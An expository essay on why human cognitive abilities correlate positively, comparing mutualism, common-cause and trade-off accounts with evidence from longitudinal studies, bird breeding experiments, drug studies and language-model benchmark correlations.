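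Van der Maas and colleagues count several other findings in favour of the mutualism model. For example, test performance in the first three years of life barely predicts performance at 18, which fits the model's equilibrium formula, where a person's final level does not depend on where they start or how fast they grow. But predictability rose with age in the same way in their simulation of a common cause, in which the abilities had correlated limits but did not help each other grow. The growth curve therefore accounts for the finding without mutualism.

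The strength of the general factor across childhood is a more demanding test of mutualism. If abilities start out uncorrelated, the factor should be weak in small children and strengthen as they grow. There is some support for this in infants, whose scores on different tests at 7 and 12 months correlate less than those of older children. Gilles Gignac, however, found the structure of the general factor fairly stable between the ages of two and a half and ten. Van der Maas and colleagues had already shown that the model can produce an early rise followed by stability if the help between abilities is stronger, at 0.065 instead of 0.05. But this creates another problem, because with 16 abilities the equilibrium formula then gives correlations of about 0.99, and at 0.067 the abilities grow without limit. A version with uneven help might do better, but the stable factor should not count as a success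 for mutualism.

### Testing mutualism by following people over time

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, compared mutualism directly with its rivals. They gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a reasoning test in which they completed patterns, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. For each ability they modelled the change between the two sessions:

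change in A = β × (earlier score on A) + γ × (earlier score on B)

The coupling γ measures whether people who start out better at B gain more on A than others with the same starting score on A. Mutualism predicts a positive coupling in both directions. Investment theory, which holds that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, predicts a positive coupling only from reasoning to vocabulary. If a single general ability fully explains the correlation, there should be no direct links between reasoning and vocabulary, only a general factor that changes over time and changes both scores.

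The mutualism model fitted much better than the others, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Better vocabulary predicted larger gains in reasoning (0.20, in standardised units), and better reasoning predicted larger gains in vocabulary (0.14). These effects are small, accounting for about 4 and 2 per cent of the differences in gains. Most of the participants were past the years of rapid growth. Average scores rose by about half a point on each test, and the standard deviation on the vocabulary test was nearly eight points.

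Two years later, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the analysis on 227 children tested at about ages six, seven and eight. The earlier paper had predicted, before its lead author received these data, that the coupling would be stronger in younger children.

| Coupling | Ages 14 to 25 | Ages 6 to 7 | Ages 7 to 8 |
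|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary to gains in reasoning | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning to gains in vocabulary | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The prediction held in every comparison, although only the increase from vocabulary to reasoning was statistically significant. The mutualism model again fitted best, and two alternative statistical models also found coupling in both directions. To check that the comparison was fair, Kievit and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which a general factor caused the growth. Their method selected the general-factor model in 999 of them.

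That simulation answers the worry that the more flexible model would be favored whatever the truth was. But it covers only the simulated kind of general factor, and two tests can give only a crude general factor. Kievit and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the first study, and it applies equally to the second. Gignac's other argument against mutualism concerns the correlations that remain among narrower abilities after g is removed, and examining it requires a much broader set of tests.

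Measurement error is a subtler problem, because it can make one ability appear to help another. Suppose that nobody's abilities changed between two sessions, that chance accounted for a tenth of the variance in reasoning scores, and that vocabulary and reasoning correlated at 0.4. A person with a large vocabulary and a middling reasoning score has probably been a little unlucky on the reasoning test, and will tend to do better next time. The change equation would show this as a coupling of about 0.11 from vocabulary to reasoning, even though neither ability helped the other. This could account for a good part of the 2017 result. In the study of children, Kievit and colleagues allowed for measurement error and found that it made almost no difference, and couplings of 0.33 and 0.45 are harder to explain this way. But their correction relied on how consistent the answers were within one session,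 so it would not account for a child's good and bad days.

The coupling between abilities may also run through the school. Kievit and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary may help a person break down a reasoning problem, but also that it may make a child look clever, so that teachers offer harder classes in which all the child's abilities improve. A family that builds a child's vocabulary may also separately speed up the child's reasoning. One of the alternative models for the children's data separates stable differences between children from changes within each child, which guards against some influences of this kind, but not those that change over time.

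Other studies that follow people over time have had mixed results. Kievit and colleagues' review describes a study across the lifespan that found coupling among speed, memory and vocabulary, which favours mutualism. A study of preschool children found that executive skills predicted gains in vocabulary, and another study found that vocabulary predicted gains in reading comprehension, but neither found the reverse. There is therefore reasonable support for the idea that some abilities help others grow. It is much less certain that most pairs of abilities help each other, and do so strongly enough to produce the whole positive manifold.

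### Why one testing session cannot separate the accounts

A single session produces one score per person on each test, so there are only the correlations among those scores to explain. *Measuring mental capacity* established that Spearman's and Thomson's models are equivalent. Van der Maas and colleagues note that mutualism with equal help between all abilities also implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. A correlation of 0.48 between two tests, for instance, could come from any of the following.

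| Account | What would produce a correlation of 0.48 | What should happen to test B if training improves performance on test A |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on g | It improves only if the training raised g |
| Sampling | Tests that use 64 and 36 per cent of the elements | It improves if the training reached elements that both tests use |
| Process overlap | A shared executive demand, with unrelated verbal and spatial skills | It improves only if the training raised an executive process that limits both tests |
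| Mutualism | Independent limits, with help of 0.26 in each direction | It improves over time, by about a quarter of the gain on A |

Testing more people would not help to choose between the rows, but adding more tests would help a little, because this can rule out particular versions of an account. For example, a mutualism model in which each ability helps only its neighbour in a circle does not match any factor model. But each account has many versions, and for most patterns of correlations at least one version fits.

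Information beyond the correlations might better show whether a common ability exists. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* suggests looking at how people's scores are arranged. If only one factor lay behind 20 tests, people's scores would all lie along a single line in the space of possible scores once random noise was removed. If the tests drew on thousands of elements, the scores could lie anywhere. But Spearman's model also gives each test a specific factor, and if those factors are lasting abilities and not noise, they too would spread people's scores away from the line.

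The models differ more clearly in the table's last column, which concerns change within a person. A high loading on the general factor doesn't show that training an ability would improve the others. In van der Maas and colleagues' simulations, an ability that helped all the others and an ability that all the others helped both had high loadings, but we would expect training to spread only from the first. Van der Maas and colleagues also say that the strongest evidence against their own model would be the discovery of a measurable variable that correlates perfectly with g. No one has found such a variable so far, which counts against a single simple cause, such as the speed of nerve signals, but a common cause made up of several brain properties could easily have escaped notice.

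## The view that gains in one ability are paid for in another

Van der Maas and colleagues allowed for some competition between abilities, but in their model most abilities help one another. Other researchers think abilities normally compete within any mind. They claim that there are trade-offs, meaning that when a system's budget or design is fixed, improving one of its abilities worsens another. They can still accept the positive manifold, because it compares different minds.

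### Four properties that conflict

Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, gathered examples from psychology, neuroscience, biology and engineering. They argue that trade-offs arise in any system with a function, whether a brain or a machine, because four desirable properties conflict:

- Performance is how well the system produces the intended result.
- Efficiency is how little time, energy, memory or material it uses.
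- Robustness is how well it keeps working despite damage, noise and other disturbances.
- Flexibility is how wide a range of inputs it can handle, including new ones.

The best-known trade-off is between speed and accuracy. Many models of decision-making explain it by assuming that people gather noisy evidence bit by bit. Suppose you have to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, and each glimpse favours the correct answer, on average, by half a standard deviation of the noise. The noise averages out over repeated glimpses, so the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of their number. You would be right 84 per cent of the time after four glimpses and 98 per cent after sixteen.

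Sometimes engineers can prove that a trade-off is unavoidable. A thermostat that reacts more strongly to changes in temperature copes better with slow changes, such as a room cooling at night, but it amplifies fast ones, such as those from another heater that someone turns on and off every few minutes. Del Giudice and Crespi explain that the gain in stability against slow disturbances exactly equals the loss against fast ones.

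Many other conflicts ease if the system can give up some of a third property. A forecaster who averages hundreds of statistical models can get predictions that are both accurate and stable, but this takes more computation. In the dots example, using extra energy to make each glimpse clearer would let you be both faster and more accurate.

Speed, accuracy and robustness in these examples are all aspects of doing a single task well, not separate abilities of the kind that intelligence tests compare. Del Giudice and Crespi accept that their framework does not directly apply when two mental systems with different functions compete, as in the proposed conflict between reasoning about objects and reasoning about people. It therefore gives little direct support to the idea that a larger vocabulary must weaken spatial reasoning. The trade-off closest to a conflict between abilities is the one between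 performance and flexibility, or between doing one thing very well and doing many things.

### Generalists and specialists

Ecologists call a species a generalist if it eats many foods or lives in many habitats, and a specialist if it keeps to a few. A generalist insect has to recognise more kinds of plant and keep track of more information about its surroundings, so it has less of its limited attention and memory for any one plant. A specialist on that plant should therefore make fewer mistakes and choose faster, although it will do badly if the plant disappears.

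Several studies, mostly of insects, support this prediction. Bernays and Funk, for example, found in 1999 that specialist aphids made faster decisions than generalist ones. But Del Giudice and Crespi describe the evidence as mixed, and some theoretical models suggest that this kind of specialisation evolves only under certain conditions, such as when wrong decisions do little harm.

If flexible thinking needs more memory and processing, generalist species should have brains that are larger or use more energy, and there is some early evidence that species with broader niches do. A generalist with a larger brain might then match specialists at several tasks but need more food. The argument that a generalist can't master any one ability is therefore strongest when brain size is fixed.

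Simple decision rules are a clearer example. Someone who picks a restaurant by price alone ignores most of the available information. Yet such one-clue rules are fast, and they can beat more elaborate methods when information is scarce or unreliable, because they are less likely to mistake noise for a pattern. They work only where the chosen clue is a good one, so a person who relies on them needs a different rule for each situation.

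Del Giudice and Crespi found that psychologists had rarely studied whether people face the same conflict. They suggest that its closest human analogue is Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which holds that abilities correlate less strongly among more able people. They also mention London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's streets but did worse than bus drivers at learning new spatial information.

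### Why people have not evolved to be cleverer

A second argument is that if a better memory or longer concentration had no drawbacks, natural selection should already have spread it through the population. In 1999 Tang and colleagues improved the memory of mice by making their brains overproduce a receptor involved in learning. Such a small genetic change could easily have arisen in nature, and because wild animals don't appear to have it, some psychologists infer that the extra memory has a hidden drawback.

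Suppose that a brain has one unit of resources to divide between abilities A and B. Each ability equals the square root of the resources devoted to it, so extra resources bring smaller and smaller gains. An even split gives each ability √0.5, or 0.707. Moving a tenth of a unit from B to A raises A by 0.067 and lowers B by 0.075. If both abilities matter equally to survival and selection has already produced the best split, a drug that improves A by diverting resources from B will do more harm than good.

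Much of the evidence comes from studies of stimulant drugs. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues found in 2009 that amphetamines helped low scorers on a test of creative word association and made high scorers worse. In such studies, performance often rises with dose up to a point and then falls.

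One explanation is that concentration is useful only up to a point. Imagine that someone has to name as many animals as possible, and moves from pets to farm animals when ideas begin to run out. Let the return from t seconds on one group be 1 − e<sup>−t/2</sup>, and suppose that each switch takes four seconds. The return per second is then

(1 − e<sup>−t/2</sup>) / (t + 4)

The rate is highest, at 0.111, when the person switches after about three seconds. A drug that made people persist two seconds longer would help someone who normally switched after one second, raising their rate from 0.079 to 0.111, but harm someone who already switched after three, lowering theirs from 0.111 to 0.102.

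But this explanation involves no loss in any other ability. The second person does worse at the same task because the drug has moved their persistence away from its best value. Upside-down U curves are therefore evidence that some mental settings have an optimum, but only weak evidence that abilities trade off against one another.

Side effects are more relevant to this view. High doses of caffeine can cause anxiety and impair fine movements, and people who can hold a lot of information in mind more often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. Savants, who combine an outstanding skill with poor ability elsewhere, are the most dramatic example that defenders of trade-offs offer. The other costs are real but small, and failing to notice one's name may be a result of good concentration. All these drugs also change how a brain uses the resources it has, so we can't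 learn from them what would happen if it had more.

### Limits that may no longer apply

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for human enhancements, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes a beneficial change should be able to explain why people have not already evolved that way. They accept that the challenge often counts against an enhancement, but they describe three kinds of good answer. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors lived as hunter-gatherers. We may value things that do not help people have more descendants. Or we may have tools that can make changes natural selection could not.

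Energy is their main example of changed conditions. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. When food was scarce, a larger or busier brain could have been a disadvantage even if it improved every mental ability. Birth also limited head size, since a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that also has to suit walking upright. Most people in rich countries now have plenty of food, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit.

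In the square-root example, this amounts to increasing the budget. If the budget grows from one unit to 1.2, each ability can get 0.6 instead of 0.5, and both rise from 0.707 to 0.775. The two abilities still trade off at any given budget.

Bostrom and Sandberg's examples of enhancements that would take advantage of plentiful food, such as slightly more brain growth before birth, are hypothetical. In the updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, so brain size is associated with only about 16 per cent of the variation in ability. They also accept that some improvements might weaken other mental abilities. People might become better at mathematics and reading, for instance, but worse at smelling or finding their way, and the exchange could still be worthwhile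 in a modern society. They are more cautious about modafinil and caffeine, because sleep has functions that scientists do not fully understand, and plentiful food would not replace those.

Their reply undermines the argument that an improvement natural selection has not provided would weaken some other ability. The improvement might instead have required more calories or made births more dangerous for our ancestors. The reply does not show that anyone can make people cleverer.

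### Kelly's argument about machines

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly applied the case for trade-offs to artificial intelligence. He argues that intelligence "is not a single dimension", so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could do. He also cites a rule of engineering: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." In his view, a mind built like a Swiss army knife would do many things adequately but none very well. Kelly expects machines to exceed us in many ways, but writes that "no one entity will do all we do better".

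The last of these claims does not follow from the others. Height and weight are separate dimensions, yet one person can be both taller and heavier than another. The fact that specialists beat generalists doesn't support the claim either. A decathlete will lose the 100 metres to a specialist sprinter and the javelin to a specialist thrower, but will beat most people at all ten events. Kelly's conclusion requires humans to be close to the limit in at least one ability, so that no generalist could pass them. He asks why we couldn't already be at the maximum, but his only support is that he sees no evidence to the contrary.

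*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, accepts that no mind can be best at everything but denies that this protects humans from being overtaken. Hoel had appealed to a "no free lunch" principle, which holds that a mind that gets better at one thing gets worse at another. The phrase comes from a theorem published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, which shows that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, over all possible sequences of heads and tails, any rule for predicting the next toss is right half the time. But in a world where patterns usually continue, a rule that predicts they will continue does much better. A mind can therefore get better at all the problems that arise while getting worse at problems that never do.

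The blog post also argues that human brains have to grow from living cells, run on little energy and manage life in a social group, while an artificial system could avoid many of these demands. Such a system might also switch between ways of thinking to suit the task, so a conflict between, say, memory and creativity would be only temporary. These are reasons to doubt that human trade-offs apply to machines, but they do not show that machines lack trade-offs of their own. The positive correlations among human abilities, which the post also cites against Hoel, are weaker evidence because they compare different people.

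Kelly's first claim does not depend on the engineering rule. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also argues that general intelligence cannot be reduced to a single quantity without arbitrary choices, and predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. This could happen without any trade-off between abilities if developers worked harder on some than on others.

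### Measuring capability and generality separately

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to test whether more capable people, animals or programs are more specialised. It separates how much they can do from how evenly they perform across tasks.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues begin with two agents that each attempt six tasks of four items. Both solve 15 of the 24 items, an average of 0.625. Agent A solves two or three items on every task, while agent B solves nearly everything on four tasks and nothing on the other two. The variance of the task scores is 0.016 for A and 0.203 for B, so A looks more general. But the tasks differ in difficulty. B does well on easy items and fails on hard ones, while A has equally mixed results at every level and gets every item from one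 subject area wrong, including the easy ones. The researchers consider B more general because it can do almost everything up to a certain difficulty.

Their measures use the share of items that an agent solves at each difficulty h, written ψ(h):

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality = 1/S

An agent's capability is the area under its curve. Its spread is zero when it solves every item up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and grows as it fails more easy items and solves more hard ones. For the two agents, suppose that a third of the items are at each of three levels of difficulty, each one unit wide.

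| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items solved | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Medium items solved | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Hard items solved | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Capability | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| Spread | 1.45 | 0.33 |
| Generality | 0.69 | 3.02 |

The two agents are equally capable, but B is more than four times as general.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also argue that limited resources can favour generality. If hard tasks need more resources than easy ones, and all tasks are equally common and equally rewarding, an agent does best by covering the easy ones first. The specialist insect, by contrast, meets the same plant again and again. On this account, whether limited resources make a mind specialise depends largely on which problems it meets.

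They then correlated capability with a normalised version of generality in 13 analyses of people, other animals and machines. If more capable agents were more specialised, the correlations would be negative. Ten were positive and three negative, with a median of 0.11. Among 496 people who solved mazes the correlation was 0.03, and among 48 people and 12 programs that continued series of letters it was 0.32. The most negative value, −0.32, came from 419 programs that classified iris flowers, but it rose to 0.11 when the researchers measured difficulty differently. The highest, 0.92, came from a comparison of object recognition in humans, monkeys and neural networks, and the researchers warn that the experiment's design may have produced it.

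These results are evidence against the idea that high capability usually comes with narrowness. They are weaker evidence about trade-offs between abilities, because most of the analyses used a single kind of task, such as mazes or odours, and all of them compared different agents. Some groups were also very small, including one of nine chess programs and one of ten rats. Specialists can still do well. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns in the letter series solved some difficult ones and achieved high capability, but they were less general than most of the people because they failed on easy series that followed a different pattern.

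## What a correlation across individuals can show about trade-offs

The argument that abilities cannot compete, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, has a close parallel in biology. An animal that puts more food and effort into breeding should have less left for staying alive, yet the birds that lay the most eggs often survive better than others of their species. Either breeding doesn't reduce survival, or comparing individuals fails to reveal that it does. Lefebvre drew the first kind of conclusion when he inferred from positive correlations across species that trade-offs are few. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong showed how comparing individuals could hide a real trade-off.

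### Big houses and big cars

Family spending illustrates their explanation. A family that spends more of its income on a house has less to spend on a car. But in a survey of many families, those with expensive houses would also tend to have expensive cars, because rich families can afford both. These facts are consistent because the trade-off concerns how one family divides its income, while the survey compares families with different incomes.

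Van Noordwijk and de Jong's model can be applied to abilities. Each individual has a budget R and gives a share a of it to ability X and the rest to ability Y:

X = aR and Y = (1 − a)R

The trade-off is strict, since at a given budget Y loses whatever X gains. To find the correlation between X and Y across individuals, take logarithms, which turn the products into sums:

ln X = ln R + ln a and ln Y = ln R + ln(1 − a)

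Suppose everyone splits their budget roughly in half, so that a = 0.5 + d, where d is small. Then ln a is approximately ln 0.5 + 2d, and ln(1 − a) is approximately ln 0.5 − 2d. For example, raising the share from 0.5 to 0.55 raises X by a tenth and lowers Y by a tenth. Suppose also that the size of a person's budget is independent of how they split it.

- Differences in budget move X and Y in the same direction, so they add Var ln R to the covariance.
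- Differences in share move X and Y in opposite directions, so they subtract 4 Var a from it.
- Both kinds of difference add to the variance of each ability, which is Var ln R + 4 Var a.

The correlation is therefore

r = (Var ln R − 4 Var a) / (Var ln R + 4 Var a)

If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 4 Var a is 0.04, and the correlation depends on how much budgets differ.

| Standard deviation of ln R | Budget of someone one standard deviation above the middle | Correlation between X and Y |
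|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% larger | −0.60 |
| 0.2 | 22% larger | 0 |
| 0.3 | 35% larger | +0.38 |
| 0.5 | 65% larger | +0.72 |

The trade-off is equally strict in every row. Someone with a budget of 135 who gives 60 per cent of it to X scores 81 on X and 54 on Y. Both scores are higher than those of a person with a budget of 100 who splits it evenly and scores 50 on each. The first person can still improve Y only by lowering X.

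According to *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites*, the model predicts a negative correlation only when individuals differ more in how they allocate resources than in how much they acquire. In the formula above, the standard deviation of ln R must be less than twice the standard deviation of a. This condition still holds if people with larger budgets split them differently, because that makes the correlation stronger, whether positive or negative, without changing its sign.

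Cognitive test batteries contain many more than two tests, and this makes a trade-off harder to see. Suppose that each person divides a budget among k abilities, and let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm of a share. An increase in one share has to come out of the other k − 1, so each of them loses only a little, and the average correlation is

r = (Var ln R − s²/(k − 1)) / (Var ln R + s²)

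If s is 0.3, people typically give an ability about 30 per cent more or less than the usual share. With two abilities, the correlation becomes positive once the standard deviation of ln R passes 0.3. With 20 abilities, the average correlation becomes positive once the standard deviation passes 0.07. It reaches 0.45, about the average for human tests, when the standard deviation is 0.29. Moderate differences in people's budgets could therefore produce the usual positive manifold even if every person faced a strict trade-off. Two abilities that competed directly for the same resource could still correlate negatively.

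### Birds that lay more eggs and survive better

Biologists can check this explanation in birds, because they can change the number of chicks in a nest. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025) combined 20 estimates from studies of natural clutch size with 58 from experiments that changed brood size. It estimated how parents' annual survival changed as the number of eggs or chicks grew relative to the species' usual clutch size. The results are in log odds, where 0 means no change and a positive number means better survival with more eggs or chicks.

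| Source of the difference in clutch or brood size | Effect on log odds of survival | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Parents naturally laid more eggs | +0.39 | 0.06 to 0.71 |
| Researchers changed the number of chicks | −0.27 | −0.50 to −0.04 |

Parent birds that laid more eggs were more likely to survive, but those given extra chicks by researchers were less likely to. Winder and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of individual birds, which includes their physical condition and surroundings. A bird in good condition can lay more eggs and still be more likely to survive, much as a rich family can have both the house and the car.

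The difference between the two kinds of study is better supported than either estimate. When Winder and colleagues measured clutch size in eggs instead of proportions, neither effect differed significantly from zero, but the two still differed from each other. The positive result might also reflect failing health, since birds may lay smaller clutches in the last year before they die.

The drop in parents' survival in the experiments was also small. Winder and colleagues projected that a bird raising a larger brood every year would usually raise slightly more young over its life, despite the risk to its survival. They conclude that this effect on survival is too weak to explain why birds do not lay more eggs. Across species, by contrast, the trade-off is strong, with some breeding fast and dying young and others breeding slowly and living long. The relationship between breeding and survival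 is clearly negative between species, positive between members of one species, and slightly negative in the experiments.

Genetic correlations can mislead in the same way. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites a meta-analysis by Chang and colleagues that found no evidence of such trade-offs at the genetic level, with survival having a positive genetic correlation with other traits overall. Genes that help an animal find more food could produce this, since they would benefit several traits at once even though the animal still had to divide its food among them. The positive genetic correlations among cognitive tests could likewise come from genes that increase a person's total resources, so they are not evidence that abilities never compete for those resources.

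### Two benchmarks that correlate both ways

In artificial intelligence, the sign of a correlation can depend on which models are in the sample. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ranked language models by their scores on six benchmarks. One of these, MATH, consists of competition mathematics problems, and another, MuSR, tests multi-step reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries.

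Across all 4,576 models, MATH and MuSR correlate at about +0.5, and every other pair of benchmarks also correlates positively. In a subset of 188 models with more detailed public scores, MATH and MuSR correlate at −0.64, and six of the 15 pairs have significantly negative correlations. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

In their introduction, Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, the number of parameters (values learned in training). This would fit the budget model. Larger models would be better at both tasks, and the trade-off would appear only among models of similar size.

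But their detailed results don't support this. If size explained the reversal, controlling for it should turn the correlation across the whole leaderboard negative. The correlation fell only to +0.32 among the 3,502 models whose size they could determine, and all 15 pairs stayed positive. In the subset, controlling for size barely changed the correlation, from −0.635 to −0.625. Size therefore explains some of the positive correlation in the full set but almost none of the negative one in the subset. Sha and Zhao acknowledge this later and suggest that selection or styles of training may be responsible.

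Selection could make the correlation negative in the subset because the subset overrepresents well-known models. If models become well known by scoring high overall, a model that is poor at mathematics will be included only if it is strong elsewhere, so strength at one task will tend to go with weakness at another. In the budget formula, the ratio of Var ln R to 4 Var a must be 3 for a correlation of +0.5 and about 0.22 for a correlation of −0.64, so it has to fall by a factor of about 14 between the full set and the subset. This factor is approximate because Sha and Zhao correlated ranks, not logarithms of scores. Choosing models of similar overall ability would lower the ratio, and so would including more models whose developers concentrated on one kind of task.

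Size may still be part of a model's budget. After Sha and Zhao controlled for it, four of the other five negative correlations in the subset became stronger. For example, the correlation between MuSR and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, went from −0.31 to −0.61. The fifth, between MATH and a collection of varied reasoning tasks, shrank from −0.21 to −0.02.

A single score summarises models badly in a group like this. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores correlate at r, no positively weighted total of them can correlate with both at more than

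√((1 + r) / 2)

At r = +0.5, the limit is 0.87. At r = −0.64 it is 0.42, so the best single ranking of the 188 models would be a poor guide to either skill. But the correlation describes how the models differ from one another. It does not show that training a model in mathematics makes it worse at reasoning about stories, and Sha and Zhao call for controlled training experiments to test whether it does.

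### Negative correlations that the method creates

People who suspect that trade-offs lie beneath a positive manifold sometimes remove the general component from the scores and look for negative correlations in what remains. This compares people as if they were all equal in general ability. But the subtraction itself makes correlations negative, so finding them is not enough to show a trade-off.

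Suppose that K standardised tests all correlate equally, so that they have the same loading on the first principal component. To remove the component, subtract each person's average from each of their scores. What remains is how far the person's score on each test lies above or below their own average, and these K residuals must add up to zero. Their total is then the same for everybody, as in the earlier example of a fixed stock that people divide among their abilities. The same formula therefore gives the correlation between any two residuals:

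r = −1 / (K − 1)

The formula does not include the original correlation between the tests, so the residual correlation is the same whether the tests correlated at 0.9, at 0.45 or not at all. It is −0.33 for 4 tests, −0.20 for 6 and −0.05 for 20. If the loadings are similar but not equal, the average residual correlation will be close to these values.

Spearman's schoolboys are a good example. Remove the first component from the four school subjects, and the residual correlations are as follows.

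| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.48 |
| French | −0.06 | – | −0.50 | −0.36 |
| English | −0.20 | −0.50 | – | −0.36 |
| Mathematics | −0.48 | −0.36 | −0.36 | – |

All six are negative, with an average of −0.33, although the original correlations range from 0.64 to 0.83. Any four subjects with similar loadings would have given the same average, so it doesn't show that doing better in French made the boys do worse in English. The correlation between French and English is further below zero than the average, but with 22 boys this could easily be chance.

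The average correlation between the residuals cannot reveal a trade-off. Like the residuals, the shares of a divided budget have a fixed total, so the average is the same whether the abilities compete strictly or are unrelated. Only the differences between pairs can be informative. A pair whose correlation is well below the average may involve some competition, and a pair well above it probably shares a narrower skill.

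A factor model avoids most of this problem because it leaves out what is specific to each test. If a single factor accounts for all the correlations, the residual correlations will be zero. But the model fits its loadings to all the correlations at once. If two memory tests share something extra, their loadings may come out too high, and the model will then predict correlations with the other tests that are larger than the real ones. This produces negative residuals between tests that do not compete at all. Negative residuals among AI benchmarks need not be evidence of a trade-off either.

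### What the positive manifold rules out

The correlations among human abilities refute the idea that people differ mainly in how they divide similar budgets. In the two-ability model, a correlation of 0.45 requires the variation due to budgets, Var ln R, to be more than two and a half times the variation due to how people divide them, 4 Var a. Any trade-offs among human abilities are therefore too weak to outweigh the differences in people's budgets, at least for the abilities that psychologists commonly test.

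The correlations do not refute Kelly and Hoel's claim, which could be right, that one person, with the time and the brain they have, must give up some of one ability to improve another. Even so, more resources could raise every ability, as in the example of plentiful food for the brain.

The budget model is too easy to use, because a believer in trade-offs can answer any positive correlation by saying that budgets must differ enough to hide them. Reznick, Nunney and Tessier (2000), in *Big houses, big cars, superfleas and the costs of reproduction*, describe a similar habit in biology. Early theories of how animals divide their resources needed breeding to have a cost, and it is easy to assume that a "logical necessity" must be true. The positive manifold is just as compatible with Thomson's overlapping elements or with mutual help between abilities, neither of which requires a trade-off,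 so showing that trade-offs could be hidden is not evidence that they exist.

Researchers could make the model testable by measuring the budget separately from the abilities and comparing individuals with equal budgets. For human minds, nobody knows what to measure. Brain size, energy use and hours of study are candidates, but two people could match on one and differ on the others. Language models are easier to compare because a developer can record how many parameters a model has and how much data and computing power went into training it. Sha and Zhao controlled only for the number of parameters, so the models could still differ greatly in training.

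### Changing the split and changing the budget

Experiments avoid the need to measure the budget. Edward and Chapman (2011) recommend assigning animals at random to groups in similar environments and then changing how much they reproduce. Random assignment should give the groups similar budgets on average, so a later difference in survival should come from the difference in breeding.

This kind of experiment tests for a trade-off by changing the demands on a budget. Other experiments enlarge the budget to test whether several abilities can rise together. *Trade‐offs in avian parental care* (McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which O'Brien and Dawson gave extra food to eastern bluebirds raising their first brood. The females were then more likely to attempt a second brood that season. This suggests that the energy spent on the first brood had been preventing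 some of them from trying again, and that extra food eased this trade-off.

An AI developer could run both kinds of experiment by training copies of the same model. To test for a trade-off, they would keep the total training fixed and vary the proportion of mathematics in the data. If more mathematics raised MATH scores and lowered MuSR scores, there would be a trade-off between the two skills at that amount of training. They could then repeat the comparison with twice as much training and see whether both scores rose.

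An experiment can still mislead if it changes more than the researchers intended. McKinnon and colleagues combined 313 estimates from 62 studies of 31 bird species. Parents worked harder when researchers enlarged their broods and less hard when researchers reduced them, and they responded more strongly to reductions. That may reflect how parents balance costs and benefits, but McKinnon and colleagues suggest that changing the number of chicks may also alter how parents judge the danger from predators. Winder and colleagues point out that extra chicks can push parents beyond what they would naturally attempt, so an experiment may reveal a cost that birds rarely face in the wild.

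Researchers who train people in one ability and test another face similar difficulties. They can give everyone the same hours of practice, but they can't easily equalise effort or motivation. If a person's vocabulary improves after a course in reasoning, it may be because reasoning helps people learn words, or because the course made them try harder on every test.

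## Where the correlations among human abilities weaken

The average correlation between human cognitive tests depends on who takes the tests and which tests they take, though psychologists usually quote it as a single figure. It tends to be lower among more able people, and lower still for a few unusual tests. Within other animal species, the average correlation between cognitive tests is often close to zero. People who believe in trade-offs between abilities look to these cases because competition hidden in the general population might show up there.

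### The law of diminishing returns

Spearman noticed that tests correlated less strongly among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs. He called this the law of diminishing returns. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived the idea in 1989 using the norming samples for the Wechsler intelligence tests. According to Detterman, Thompson and Plomin, correlations among the subtests were more than twice as large in low-IQ groups as in high-IQ groups.

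*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance and variance* reports a smaller difference in a larger sample of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on one test and compared the two groups on seven others. The table shows the share of variance that the first principal component captured in each group. The average correlations are approximate values calculated from that share.

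| Test used to divide the children | First component, low scorers | First component, high scorers | Average correlation, low scorers | Average correlation, high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 43.6% | 36.2% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Spatial relations | 52.9% | 46.2% | 0.45 | 0.37 |
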